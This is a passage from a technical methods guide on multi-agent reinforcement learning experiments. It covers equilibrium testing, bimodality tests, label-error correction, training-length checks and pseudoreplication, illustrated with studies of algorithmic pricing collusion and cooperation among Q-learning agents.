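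*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) makes this precise with equivalence mappings, which rename states, actions and observations without changing the game. Two joint policies belong in the same class if such a mapping turns one into the other. The same applies to agents that invent their own signals, the subject of *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021). If red means "left" in one run and "right" in another, the two languages may be identical apart from the swap. Equal returns don't show that two policies are equivalent, since quite different policies can have the same return. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns the mappings from a pool of trained policies, but one of its two training objectives assumes that some policies in the pool are equivalent.

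Whether to merge endings depends on the research question. If agents from different runs will later have to work together, the choice of lever matters, because two pairs that settled at random among the nine will match only one time in nine. In the narrow passage from the previous section, a researcher can merge the two endings when studying whether one agent always gives way, but not when studying which agent does. If the agents have different abilities or rewards, swapping them changes the game, so the endings are different outcomes.

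### Testing whether an outcome is an equilibrium

A run can earn the label "cooperation" without having reached an equilibrium. To check, compute each agent's *best-response gain*, the most it could add to its payoff by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs:

$$g_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi).$$

Here $u_i$ is agent $i$'s expected payoff, $\pi$ is the joint policy, and $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the policies of all the other agents. The joint policy is an equilibrium exactly when every gain is zero. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) adds the gains into a single number, NashConv, but keeping them separate shows which agents would gain by changing policy.

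Suppose two Stag Hunt players each still choose hare 10% of the time. Stag earns 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 on average and hare earns 3, so each player averages 3.54. A player who switched to always hunting stag would earn 3.6, or 0.06 more, so this is not exactly an equilibrium, though most people would label it stag.

The calculation works because freezing all the other agents turns the game into a single-agent problem, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains. A computer can solve that problem exactly in small games, but in large games researchers train a new agent against the frozen agents. *NashPG* (2025) uses both methods, training the new agent for 10,000 updates in the larger games.

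A trained deviator may miss the best strategy, so the gain it finds is only a lower bound on the gain available. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) therefore trains three deviators with different learning methods and reports the largest gain. Two of them recovered at least 94% of the value found by the third in every environment. This agreement is reassuring, but all three could have missed the same strategy. A clear gain proves that the run did not end at an equilibrium, but finding no gain is only weaker evidence that it did.

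The test also needs a tolerance. The environment audit in *Coopetition-Gym v1* counted a deviation as exploitative if the deviator gained anything while its partners lost. Slowly withdrawing cooperation near the end of an episode met this definition in 6 of 20 environments, but the gains were between 0.004% and 0.41% of the baseline return. A tolerance of 1% would have excluded all six.

### The audit of 1,024 pricing pairs

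*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) applied the exact test to 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers trained with separate seeds. Each seller chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so there were 225 possible situations. The mean collusion index was 0.668, about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

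Earlier work had attributed such prices to a cartel sustained by punishment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to undercut the other for one period. The other seller cut its price in response, and then both returned to their old prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced this pattern and found that undercutting lost money in 92% of pairs.

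They then held one seller's strategy fixed at a time and calculated the other's best strategy. In 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one seller could still gain by deviating. The average gain was 17.5% of discounted profit. The count includes gains of any size, but half of all sellers could gain at least 16.2%, so at least half of the pairs contained a seller who could gain that much. Giving the deviating seller a longer memory would not change the result, because the fixed seller reacts only to the last period's prices and the best strategy against it needs to remember only those prices.

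The two tests disagree because they cover different deviations. In the one-period test, the seller undercuts once and then returns to its old policy. In the other, the seller uses the best strategy, which can keep deviating and plan around the partner's reaction. Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their runs were equilibria along the path of normal play, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso understand that calculation to have checked only single-step improvements there. Ye's deviation tests have a similar limit, because they cover every size of price cut but each cut lasts one period.

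The audit also shows that a response to a deviation is easy to misread. When the researchers forced a seller to *raise* its price, which would help a cartel, the partner still cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations eventually led to the same long-run prices. Those pairs would return to their old prices after any disturbance, so the return alone is no evidence of punishment.

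In all but one case, the pairs in this population settled on stable, high prices that were not an equilibrium. They settled because exploration had faded and neither seller ever tried the deviations that would have been profitable. It is therefore more accurate to say which *outcome* a run reached, and to use "equilibrium" only for runs that pass a best-response test at a stated tolerance. Theoretical results about which equilibria are stable also don't directly apply to resting points that aren't equilibria.

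This may not hold beyond the audit, which covers one pricing game and agents that learn with tables. Longer training may also narrow the gap. The average gain was 10.4% in five further pairs trained until their policies stopped changing.

The label also applies to the pair rather than to each seller. When frozen sellers from different runs were paired, the mean index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Labelling all 2,048 sellers separately would not give 2,048 independent observations of collusion.

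### Labelling by strategy

When a policy is small enough to write out in full, a run's label can describe the strategy itself. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) studied pairs of Q-learning agents that remember only the last round. Each agent's strategy is one choice for each of the four ways that round could have gone, so there are 16 possible strategies and 256 pairs. Schaefer simulated 150,000 combinations of payoffs and learning settings with 100 runs each, then used the final Q-tables to work out how play would continue from each of the four situations.

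A pair counts as cooperative if it always escapes from mutual defection and neither agent ever gets stuck cooperating against a defector more than half the time. In most cooperative pairs, both agents always cooperated, both played win-stay lose-shift, or both alternated together between cooperating and defecting. After a one-sided defection, two win-stay lose-shift agents both defect for one round and then cooperate again. The table compares these pairs with two that Schaefer classes as non-cooperative.

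| What both agents play | Cooperation rate, starting from mutual cooperation | Cooperation rate, starting from mutual defection | Schaefer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% | Cooperative |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 100% | 100% | Cooperative |
| Alternate together | 50% | 50% | Cooperative |
| Grim trigger (never forgive a defection) | 100% | 0% | Non-cooperative |
| Always defect | 0% | 0% | Non-cooperative |

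A rule that classified pairs as cooperative when their cooperation rate was above 60% would exclude the alternating pairs, which Schaefer counts as cooperative. If play started from mutual cooperation, this rule would also include the grim-trigger pairs, which Schaefer does not count as cooperative.

The first two rows have identical cooperation rates, but only one of them can be an equilibrium. In Schaefer's payoffs, mutual cooperation earns $r$ (less than 1), mutual defection earns 0 and a lone defector earns 1. Against a partner who always cooperates, defecting in every round earns 1 instead of $r$, so there is always a gain. Against win-stay lose-shift, a defection earns 1 and then 0, where cooperation would have earned $r$ twice. With discount factor $\delta$, defecting doesn't pay if

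$$r(1+\delta) \ge 1.$$

With $r = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the left side is 1.14, so the win-stay lose-shift pair is at an equilibrium and the pair that always cooperates is not.

The measured outcome also depends on whether the agents are still exploring. Suppose two grim-trigger agents each choose a random action 1% of the time, the lowest exploration rate in Schaefer's simulations. About once in 100 rounds, one of them defects by accident, which ends cooperation. Cooperation resumes only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, about once in 40,000 rounds. The pair's long-run cooperation rate is therefore about 0.25%, compared with 100% when exploration is off and play starts from mutual cooperation.

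Schaefer does not count grim trigger as cooperative, because cooperation should survive a single deviation. This definition is reasonable, but it affects the main result. Schaefer found a clear boundary between the payoffs that lead to cooperation and those that lead to defection, but could not find a similarly clear pattern when unforgiving strategies counted as cooperative. When a finding depends this much on a definition, readers need the counts for each strategy as well as the total.

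### Two groups or one wide spread

Researchers can't read a strategy directly from a large neural network, so they usually have only one or a few scores per run. The first step in checking whether those scores fall into groups is to plot every run as its own point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found successful and failing groups of seeds among models of the same size. As models grew, the most common score jumped suddenly, but the mean hid the split by rising more gradually. The study counted runs above 20% accuracy as successes, then examined how often runs succeeded separately from how well the successful ones did.

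People easily see clusters in small random samples, so a plot needs some kind of check. The usual one is Hartigan's dip test, the test for a single peak mentioned earlier. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, describe how it works. Draw the curve $F_n(x)$, the fraction of runs that scored $x$ or less. For a distribution with one peak, such a curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between $F_n$ and the closest curve $G$ of that shape:

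$$\text{Dip}(F_n) = \min_{G}\, \max_x |F_n(x) - G(x)|.$$

The p-value is the share of same-sized samples from a flat distribution that have a dip at least as large.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* claims that runs split into two groups only if this test gives p below 0.05. In one environment, agents chose both how much to cooperate and how much to take for themselves. At one setting, the average amount taken was unexpectedly higher than at neighbouring settings, perhaps because some runs had gone to a high attractor and others to a low one. With 30 seeds, the dip statistic was 0.055 and p was 0.88, so the researchers withdrew the claim of two attractors.

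They were right to withdraw it, but they then described the results as having a single peak with high variance, which the test can't establish. A high p-value means only that the data are compatible with one peak, and data from just 30 runs are compatible with many other distributions too.

If 27 of 30 runs score exactly 0.9 and three score exactly 0.1, a plot clearly shows two groups. But the dip is only half the smaller group's share, or 0.05, which is less than the 0.055 that gave p = 0.88. The test therefore can't detect an outcome that only 10% of 30 runs reach, however far its scores are from the rest.

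The dip test does better when both groups are large and far apart. Di Martino and colleagues tested samples of 20 to 50 points from two groups that were at least eight standard deviations apart, and the test detected the two groups at least 97% of the time. In *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, two equal groups had to be about 2.4 standard deviations apart before the test reliably detected them, even with 31,000 points. More data wouldn't help much, because two equal bell curves less than two standard deviations apart combine into a distribution with only one peak. To find out what the test would detect in a planned study, a researcher can simulate groups of plausible sizes and distances apart and count how often the test rejects a single peak.

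The dip test is also stricter than its 5% level suggests. Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2016), in *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, drew samples of 50 from distributions with one peak. In two typical cases, the dip test wrongly rejected a single peak about 1% of the time, while their own test did so 6% to 7% of the time. The dip test compares the data with a flat distribution, which is the hardest single-peaked shape to tell from two peaks. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), which used small samples of animal measurements, instead compares the data with a single-peaked curve fitted to them, which detects two groups more readily.

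This makes borderline results hard to interpret. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* reports that ten runs form two groups, with 40% near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80, and says that the dip test rejects a single peak at p = 0.07. That p-value is above the usual 5% threshold, but with so few runs and such a strict test, it is hardly evidence against two groups either. The study also found that a two-group model fits much better than a one-group model. This is some evidence for two groups, though such comparisons can favour two groups merely because a single group is lopsided.

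Before testing, researchers should check that all the runs come from the same condition. The 16 MATD3 runs described earlier, for which the test rejected a single peak, were pooled from different reward settings to get a larger sample, so the two clusters may come partly from the settings and not only from the seeds. MADDPG, a related algorithm, gave a similar result (p = 0.005), but a third, M3DDPG, did not (p = 0.349), though its plot looked similar. The difference between those p-values does not show that the algorithms behave differently.

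Very large studies have the opposite problem, because the test can detect a second peak too small to matter. Di Martino and colleagues give an example where the test does not reject a single peak with 1,000 points but does with 100,000. *Good things peak in pairs* recommends also looking at the distribution whenever different measures of bimodality disagree.

An outcome frequency can still be meaningful if the scores form one wide spread. An example is the share of runs in which agents cooperate at least half the time. This share depends more on the chosen threshold, however, and it would be a mistake to call it the frequency of an attractor.

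### Correcting for wrong labels

Any automatic labelling rule makes some mistakes, for example because a few evaluation episodes gave an unrepresentative picture of a population. These mistakes don't simply cancel out. The rule's *sensitivity* $q_1$ is the chance that it flags a run that truly reached the outcome, and its *specificity* $q_0$ is the chance that it correctly leaves other runs unflagged. If the true frequency is $p$, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the expected observed frequency as

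$$p_{\text{obs}} = q_1\, p + (1 - q_0)(1 - p).$$

Suppose 10% of runs end in conflict, and the rule has 95% sensitivity and 5% false positives. It flags 0.95 × 10% = 9.5% of all runs correctly and 0.05 × 90% = 4.5% wrongly, so the observed frequency is 14%. The same rule does far more damage to rarer outcomes:

| True frequency | Observed frequency | Share of flagged runs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
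| 0% | 5% | 100% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |
| 10% | 14% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% |

More runs would not help, because they only make the estimate of the wrong number more precise. Solving the equation for $p$ gives the correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$\hat p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the example, this is (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.10. With more than two classes, the same method requires solving a set of equations that use a table of how often each true class receives each label.

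The formula applies to any yes/no label, though it now appears mostly in work on language models that grade other models' answers, such as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The error rates must be measured on runs whose true class is known, perhaps from close inspection or a much more thorough test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) checked 164 cases by hand. Its labeller correctly flagged 61 of the 70 true cases and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 94.

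Those 94 cases give a 95% interval for the false-positive rate of about 0.7% to 9%. For an observed frequency of 14% and a sensitivity of 95%, that range alone means the corrected frequency could be anywhere from 6% to 14%. The study resampled the error rates along with the data, so its confidence intervals included the uncertainty in both.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a weak labeller makes the correction unstable. The correction divides the sampling error by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$. When sensitivity and specificity are both 70%, this divisor is 0.4, so the error bar becomes 2.5 times as wide, and offsetting that takes more than six times as many runs.

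The method also provides little information when the rule flags no runs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this case. If a rule catches only 20% of true cases and never raises a false alarm, zero flags in 100 runs still allow a true frequency of up to about 15%. If the rule's sensitivity hasn't been measured, zero flags put no upper limit on the true frequency.

All of this assumes the error rates are the same for every run. They often differ, because most mistakes happen near the threshold and one algorithm may produce more borderline runs than another. Measuring the error rates separately for each condition is safer.

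Reporting the frequency at several thresholds is the best protection against a badly placed one. In one study of 30 runs, for example, 21 populations might cooperate more than 85% of the time, six less than 15%, and the other three 45%, 55% and 65%. In a second study, the 30 rates might be spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

| Threshold for "cooperative" | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 60% |
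| 50% | 77% | 50% |
| 60% | 73% | 40% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% |

In the first study, the threshold makes little difference, and a two-threshold rule would classify 70% of runs as cooperative and 20% as defecting, leaving 10% unclassified. In the second, the frequency of each outcome depends almost entirely on the threshold, so a plot of all 30 rates is more informative than any single percentage.

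## Deciding how long each run must last

An outcome label describes a population at the step where training stopped. A longer run might have produced a different label if the agents were still learning, had reached a state that lasts a long time but eventually breaks down, or would never have settled. The benchmark defaults of 2 and 20 million steps are computing budgets, so reaching them doesn't rule out any of these cases.

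The agents in *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* learn where to move on a ring of patches. After 200 training episodes, total welfare was higher when cooperators and defectors learned at the same rate (1,977) than when only cooperators learned (1,759). When the researchers extended training to 1,600 episodes for three seeds per condition, the order reversed, with welfare at 1,587 for equal learning rates and 1,731 when only cooperators learned. With another pair of learning rates, bands of agents travelled around the ring in all ten seeds at episode 200. In the five seeds that trained for 1,600 episodes, travel was intermittent because the agents' shared preference for one direction kept weakening and reversing. The 100% frequency at episode 200 therefore did not hold over longer training.

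### Waiting until strategies stop changing

Researchers can stop each run when the agents' behaviour stops changing, rather than after a fixed number of steps. In their 2020 study of pricing algorithms, Calvano and colleagues stopped a session once neither seller had changed its preferred price in any of the 225 possible situations for 100,000 consecutive periods, or after one billion periods if that never happened. Nearly all sessions met the criterion. The average time ranged from about 400,000 periods to several million, depending on how much the sellers explored, and was 850,000 for a mid-range amount of exploration.

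Checking strategies rather than prices was sensible. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, 36% of sessions ended in a price cycle, where prices keep changing although the strategies are fixed. A rule that required constant prices would never have stopped those sessions.

The sellers took so long partly because each had to estimate 3,375 values, one for every price in every situation, and had to try each price in each situation many times to estimate its value. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adds that sellers can't learn to collude while their rival is still choosing prices at random, because a random rival doesn't punish price cuts. A run that stops while the sellers are still exploring heavily has therefore had no real chance to reach collusion.

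This rule shows that learning has ended, but not that the outcome would survive if the sellers kept experimenting. The sellers chose a random price with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ in period $t$, so they experimented less over time. With $\beta = 10^{-5}$, a seller in a session that stops at 850,000 periods makes about 35 random choices in the last 100,000. If the session continued forever, the seller would make only about 20 more. The strategies stay the same largely because the sellers have almost stopped trying anything else.

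The same problem affects neural networks whose learning rate or exploration falls to zero at the planned end of training. They will look settled at that step whether training lasts one million steps or fifty million. Stretching the schedule over a longer run doesn't solve this, because it changes learning throughout the run and is in effect a different algorithm. To find out whether an outcome lasts, researchers should continue the run with exploration and learning rate held at a level that still allows change. In the study of moving agents, exploration fell to 1% by episode 160 and then stayed there, so the longer runs were true continuations of the shorter ones.

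### Outcomes that last until a rare event

If agents do keep experimenting, an outcome can look permanent just because the event that would end it is rare. Suppose 20 hunters play the Stag Hunt in rounds. Each hunter picks the animal that was the better choice given how many hunted stag in the last round, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ picks the other animal by mistake. When all of them hunt stag, six mistakes in one round push the share of stag hunters below 3/4, and everyone then switches to hare. Getting back to stag takes 16 mistakes in one round.

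If hunters make mistakes 10% of the time, all-stag lasts about 90 rounds on average. If they make mistakes 1% of the time, it lasts about 29 million rounds. At the 1% rate, only about 3% of stag populations would break down within a million rounds, so researchers who stopped there would probably conclude that stag is a lasting outcome.

As $\epsilon$ shrinks, 16 simultaneous mistakes become far rarer than six, so all-hare is the stochastically stable outcome here. Foster and Young (1990) introduced the concept of stochastic stability. In 1993, Young used it to select among equilibria, and Kandori, Mailath and Rob did so separately. Zhang and colleagues explain that without mistakes, every strict equilibrium is a resting point and the one the agents reach depends on where they start, whereas with mistakes there is a single long-run distribution, which is the same wherever they start.

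Which equilibrium survives depends on how agents make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues describe learning rules for which, under certain conditions, only the equilibria with the highest total payoff are stochastically stable. But a researcher can't determine how long to train from stochastic stability alone. In the example, the stable outcome is the same at both mistake rates, but the lifetime of all-stag differs by a factor of more than 300,000.

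### Why collusion without memory has to end

Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, worked out both the long-run outcome and the time it takes to arrive. In their main simulations, two sellers choose among 100 prices between 0.1 and 1. The cheaper seller gets the whole market, and equal prices split it. Both sellers charging 0.1 is the only equilibrium. The sellers have no memory of past prices, so each keeps just one estimated value $Q(a)$ per price $a$. After earning profit $u$ at that price, a seller updates its estimate:

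$$Q(a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(a) + \alpha\left[u + \delta \max_{a'} Q(a')\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the discount factor, the weight on future profit.

If the sellers never experiment, they can get stuck at any common price. Suppose both charge 0.8 and earn 0.4 each. Charging slightly less would nearly double a seller's profit, but if the seller's estimate of that profit is too low, it never tries the lower price and so never corrects the estimate.

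Xu and Zhao proved that when each seller experiments with a small constant probability $\epsilon$, a chain of single experiments leads from any collusive resting point down to the lowest price. Leaving the lowest price takes at least two simultaneous experiments. A single experiment has a probability of order $\epsilon$ and two simultaneous ones have a probability of order $\epsilon^2$, so the long-run share of time spent colluding goes to zero as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

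Yet simulations of memoryless sellers regularly end in collusion. Xu and Zhao trace this to the term $\delta \max Q$ in the update. With $\delta = 0.9$, the value of both sellers charging 0.8 forever is 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. If one seller tries a price of 0.1, it earns 0.1, but the update moves its estimate for that price towards 0.1 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.7. If both sellers charged 0.1 forever, the value would be 0.5. The estimate is inflated because it is calculated as if the seller will return to its best price in the next period.

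Later, when the sellers undercut each other down to such low prices, they learn that those prices earn less than expected, and both jump back to higher ones. Each price war removes some of the inflation, but experiments with unprofitable prices put it back.

### The expected time to collapse

Xu and Zhao approximate this tug-of-war by a random walk. The walk starts at position 0, and collusion ends when it reaches position $L$. At each step it moves one place forward with probability $p$, one place back with probability $q$, or stays put. (At position 0 it can't move back.) Let $d_l$ be the expected time to get from position $l$ to $l+1$ for the first time. Then $d_0 = 1/p$ and

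$$d_l = \frac{1}{p} + \frac{q}{p}\, d_{l-1},$$

because every step back means covering the previous stretch again. Adding up these times gives the expected time to collapse:

$$H = \frac{1}{p-q}\left(L - q\cdot\frac{1-(q/p)^L}{p-q}\right), \quad \text{provided } p \text{ and } q \text{ differ.}$$

$H$ grows roughly in proportion to $L$ if forward moves are more likely than backward ones, and exponentially in $L$ if backward moves are more likely.

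Xu and Zhao fitted the model to 100 simulations for each combination of settings. The walk gets longer as $\alpha(1-\delta)$ falls, with $\log L = -2.154 - 1.563 \log[\alpha(1-\delta)]$. When both sellers experiment at random, $p = 0.037 + 0.347\,\alpha\delta$ and $q = 0.031 + 0.609\,\alpha\delta$. More patient sellers therefore have a longer walk and a stronger pull backwards. The table applies these formulas to a learning rate of 0.1. One time unit is $1/\epsilon$ periods, the average gap between one seller's experiments.

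| Discount factor | Length $L$ | Forward, $p$ | Backward, $q$ | Expected time to collapse (units) | In periods, if $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12.5 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 2,700 | 270 million |
| 0.65 | 21.9 | 6.0% | 7.1% | 21,000 | 2.1 billion |
| 0.80 | 52.5 | 6.5% | 8.0% | 19 million | 1.9 trillion |

Collusion is temporary in every row, but a researcher who limited each run to one billion periods would see most of the collapses in the first row and almost none in the last, and might conclude that only patient sellers collude permanently.

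A simulation can't step through trillions of periods one at a time. Between experiments, though, these sellers follow a fixed path, so Xu and Zhao calculated where each path led and jumped to the next experiment. Even so, in 7% of the settings where both sellers experimented at random, collusion did not collapse within the limit of about 10 billion time units. The longest average time to collapse that they could measure was 6.1 billion units, compared with 140,000 when only one seller experimented. This difference supports their explanation that experiments by both sellers sustain collusion.

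Lowering the learning rate doesn't always delay collapse. With a discount factor of 0.75, lowering it first lengthened the time to collapse, then shortened it sharply, then lengthened it again. A training length that is enough for one learning rate may therefore be far too short for another.

The proof covers memoryless agents in a class of games with a single equilibrium, and assumes that agents are about equally likely to try any experiment, however much it lowers their payoff. Xu and Zhao note that if agents avoid experiments that lower their payoff a lot, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be stochastically stable under some conditions. Calvano and colleagues' sellers remember the previous prices and eventually stop experimenting, so the proof doesn't imply that their collusion would collapse.

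### Populations that never settle

In some games, strategies cycle or move chaotically without settling. In *Convergence and Connectivity*, Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025) simulated Q-learning on random networks where each agent plays the same kind of game with all its neighbours. In two of their three games, the best responses form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. They ran each simulation for 4,000 steps and examined the last 300. A simulation counted as converged if no strategy probability moved by more than 0.001% of its maximum and the average variance was below 0.01.

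The number of neighbours each agent has matters more for convergence than the size of the population. In one of the games, when each pair of agents had a 5% chance of being linked, moderate exploration was enough for convergence with more than 150 agents, even though learning could fail to converge with just 25 agents when the chance was 75%. An agent has about seven neighbours on average in the larger population and 18 in the smaller one.

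Leonte and colleagues also proved that with enough exploration relative to the number of links, an idealized continuous version of this learning reaches the same equilibrium from every starting point. The outcome then doesn't depend on the seed, so a single run is enough to find it. However, heavy exploration moves this equilibrium further from an ordinary equilibrium.

Thresholds like these can be wrong in both directions. A drift just small enough to pass a 300-step check could add up to about 10% over three million steps. A simulation that is still moving at step 4,000 may be cycling forever or spiralling slowly inwards. Comparing the size of the swings in two later windows helps to tell which, because the swings shrink in an inward spiral but stay the same size in a steady cycle.

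Labelling a run by its state at a single step is especially misleading when the population cycles. Suppose every population cooperates for 70% of each cycle and defects for the other 30%, and the seed determines when each phase starts. At any given step, about 70% of runs would be labelled as cooperation and 30% as defection. This would look like two basins of attraction, even though all the runs follow the same cycle. Such runs need a separate class, or a measure averaged over many whole cycles.

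### When one long run can replace many

In the cycling example, one long run would give the correct 70% share of time. More generally, one long run can replace many short ones if the process is *ergodic*, meaning that the share of time it spends in each state is eventually the same from every starting point. A process whose runs settle permanently in different basins is not ergodic, so each run counts as a single observation, however long it lasts.

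Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, checked whether their simulations ran long enough for the initial values to stop affecting the results. Their agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, remember one round and never stop exploring, so they keep moving between strategies and there is no final outcome. For each combination of learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor, Meylahn and Schäfer ran ten simulations from very different initial values. Some started with every estimate at its maximum or minimum, some at a known equilibrium, and some at random. After 200 million periods, they compared the share of time each simulation had spent in each of five main strategy pairs. If no two simulations differed by more than 5 percentage points, they treated the initial values as no longer having an effect.

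Many settings with slow learning or little exploration failed the test, and in some of them the shares still depended on the starting point after 200 million periods. In one intermediate case, the shares seemed to be converging, but the simulations stayed in one strategy pair for so long at a time that the results were unreliable.

Long stays in each outcome make the measured share of cooperation less precise. Suppose a process alternates between cooperation and defection and stays in each for ten million periods on average. A run of 200 million periods then gives about as much information as 20 independent snapshots, so the measured share of cooperation has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. For ten runs of that length to agree to within 5 points, the average stay would have to be roughly 200,000 periods.

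Where the test succeeded, cooperation was often the more common state. Suppose a lone defector earns 1, mutual cooperation earns 0.8, mutual defection 0.1 and a lone cooperator 0, and agents explore 10% of the time. Meylahn and Schäfer's formula then predicts mostly cooperation when the discount factor exceeds about 0.54. Agents with just one round of memory can therefore sustain cooperation while exploring at a constant rate, unlike Xu and Zhao's sellers.

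Researchers who build agent-based models use more formal tests, which Grazzini described in 2012. To test whether a single simulation is *stationary* (whether its statistical behaviour has stopped changing over time), they divide it into windows and note whether each window's average is above or below the overall average. If the behaviour has stopped changing, the windows above and below should come in random order. With ten of each, a random order has about 11 unbroken streaks on average. If the first ten windows are all above and the last ten all below, there are only two streaks, which is strong evidence of a drift. To test for ergodicity, they compare the window averages from one long simulation with averages from many separate simulations.

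A stationarity test on one run can't distinguish a lasting state from one that has yet to break down. The run in the example would pass easily for millions of rounds while all the hunters hunted stag. The ergodicity test can reveal the problem, but only if some of the other simulations ended in a different state. For neural networks, the comparison already requires many runs, so separate runs are the safer default.

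### Testing a training length

A practical check is to choose a training length, then continue some of the runs for several times as long:

1. Save everything needed to resume training, including the optimizer's internal state and any stored experience, as well as the agents' weights.
2. Choose the runs to extend at random within each outcome class. Extending only the ones that look unstable would exaggerate the rate of change.
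3. Continue with the same settings, and apply the same labelling rule at regular intervals. Count a change only if the new label holds at the next check too, so that a noisy evaluation doesn't count as a change.
4. Record when each change happened and in which direction.

Most extended runs will probably end without a change. Statisticians call these runs *censored*, because the change may still happen later. Their duration should still count when estimating the rate of change. If that rate is constant, the best estimate is the number of changes divided by the total time over which the runs could have changed.

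Suppose a researcher extends 20 runs by up to ten million steps each. Three change class, after two, five and nine million steps, and the other 17 don't. The three runs add up to 16 million steps and the other 17 to 170 million, so the rate is 3 / 186, or 0.016 changes per million steps. Using only the three runs that changed would give one change per 5.3 million steps, a rate more than ten times too high.

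Seeing no changes at all still leaves an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate is $r$ changes per million steps, the chance of seeing none in 20 runs, each extended by one million steps, is $e^{-20r}$. This falls to 5% at

$$r = \frac{\ln 20}{20} \approx 0.15.$$

At 95% confidence, the rate could therefore be as high as 0.15 changes per million steps. At that rate, a run would have a $1 - e^{-1.5}$, or 78%, chance of changing class over ten million steps. So twenty unchanged runs are very weak evidence that an outcome will last ten times longer than the extension did.

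| Extension of each of 20 runs, with no changes | Upper limit on changes per million steps | Upper limit on the chance of a change within ten million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million steps | 0.15 | 78% |
| 5 million steps | 0.03 | 26% |
| 10 million steps | 0.015 | 14% |
| 29 million steps | 0.005 | 5% |

The limits apply to the 20 runs as a group, but some outcomes break down much more easily than others. If only five of the 20 runs ended in cooperation, extending them by one million steps gives a limit for cooperation of 0.6 changes per million steps. At that rate, almost every cooperative run would change within ten million steps.

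All of these figures assume a constant rate. The rate often falls, either because exploration is fading or because the less stable populations change early and the more stable ones remain. It can also rise, which is more dangerous because it makes the limits too low. In Xu and Zhao's model, collusion can't collapse until the walk has covered its whole length. With a learning rate of 0.02 and a discount factor of 0.5, their fitted formulas give an average collapse time of about 43,000 units. If a researcher watched 20 such runs for the first 10,000 units, almost certainly none would collapse. The constant-rate calculation would then give an upper limit of 78% on the chance of collapse over 100,000 units, while the model implies that about 99% of runs would have collapsed by then.

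Extending 200 runs by one million steps gives the same calculated limit as extending 20 runs by ten million, but only the longer extension can reveal a rate that rises later. It is therefore better to extend at least a few runs to the full training length that the conclusion is meant to cover. If runs change class, researchers can report the outcome frequencies at several training lengths, along with the number of changes in each direction. If five runs changed from cooperation to defection and five others changed from defection to cooperation, the frequencies would stay the same even though none of those ten outcomes was permanent.

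## Dividing effort between training runs and evaluation episodes

Once the training length is fixed, researchers can spend the rest of their computing time on training more populations or on playing more evaluation episodes with each one. An episode takes far less computing time than training a population, but extra episodes only give information about the populations already trained.

### What counts as one observation

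*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, gives the example of a simulated network that sends a million packets in one run, with one seed and one layout. The run is a single experimental unit observed a million times. Treating the packets as independent observations is called *pseudoreplication*. The guide recommends finding the level at which the conditions are redrawn, reducing each unit at that level to one number, and calculating all statistics from those numbers.

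Biologists face the same problem. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, checked a random sample of animal studies that treated the parents and measured the offspring. Of these, 22% replicated the right unit, 46% had pseudoreplication, and 32% gave too little information to tell.

Suppose a study trains 10 populations of 8 agents, saves 20 checkpoints of each population and plays every checkpoint once on the same 50 maps. It has 80 agents, 200 checkpoints and 10,000 episodes, but only 10 observations of the outcome of training. The eight agents in a population learned by reacting to each other, so if one ends up in conflict, the others do too. The 20 checkpoints of a population come from the same training run. Using the same maps for every run creates a separate problem. If those maps happen to be easy, all ten scores are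 too high, and training more populations would not reveal it.

*LocusRL* (2026), a study of language models in competitive games, reports both its number of evaluation games and its number of independent blocks. Its larger batch has 5,040 evaluation games and 28 trained checkpoints, but these come from four methods trained on seven seeds, so the comparison between methods has only seven independent blocks.

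### Pairings between populations

Researchers sometimes make agents from different runs play each other, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did with their frozen sellers. There are $n(n-1)/2$ ways to pair $n$ populations, so 40 runs give 780 pairings. Each population takes part in 39 of them, and a population with an unusual convention will do badly in nearly all of its pairings.

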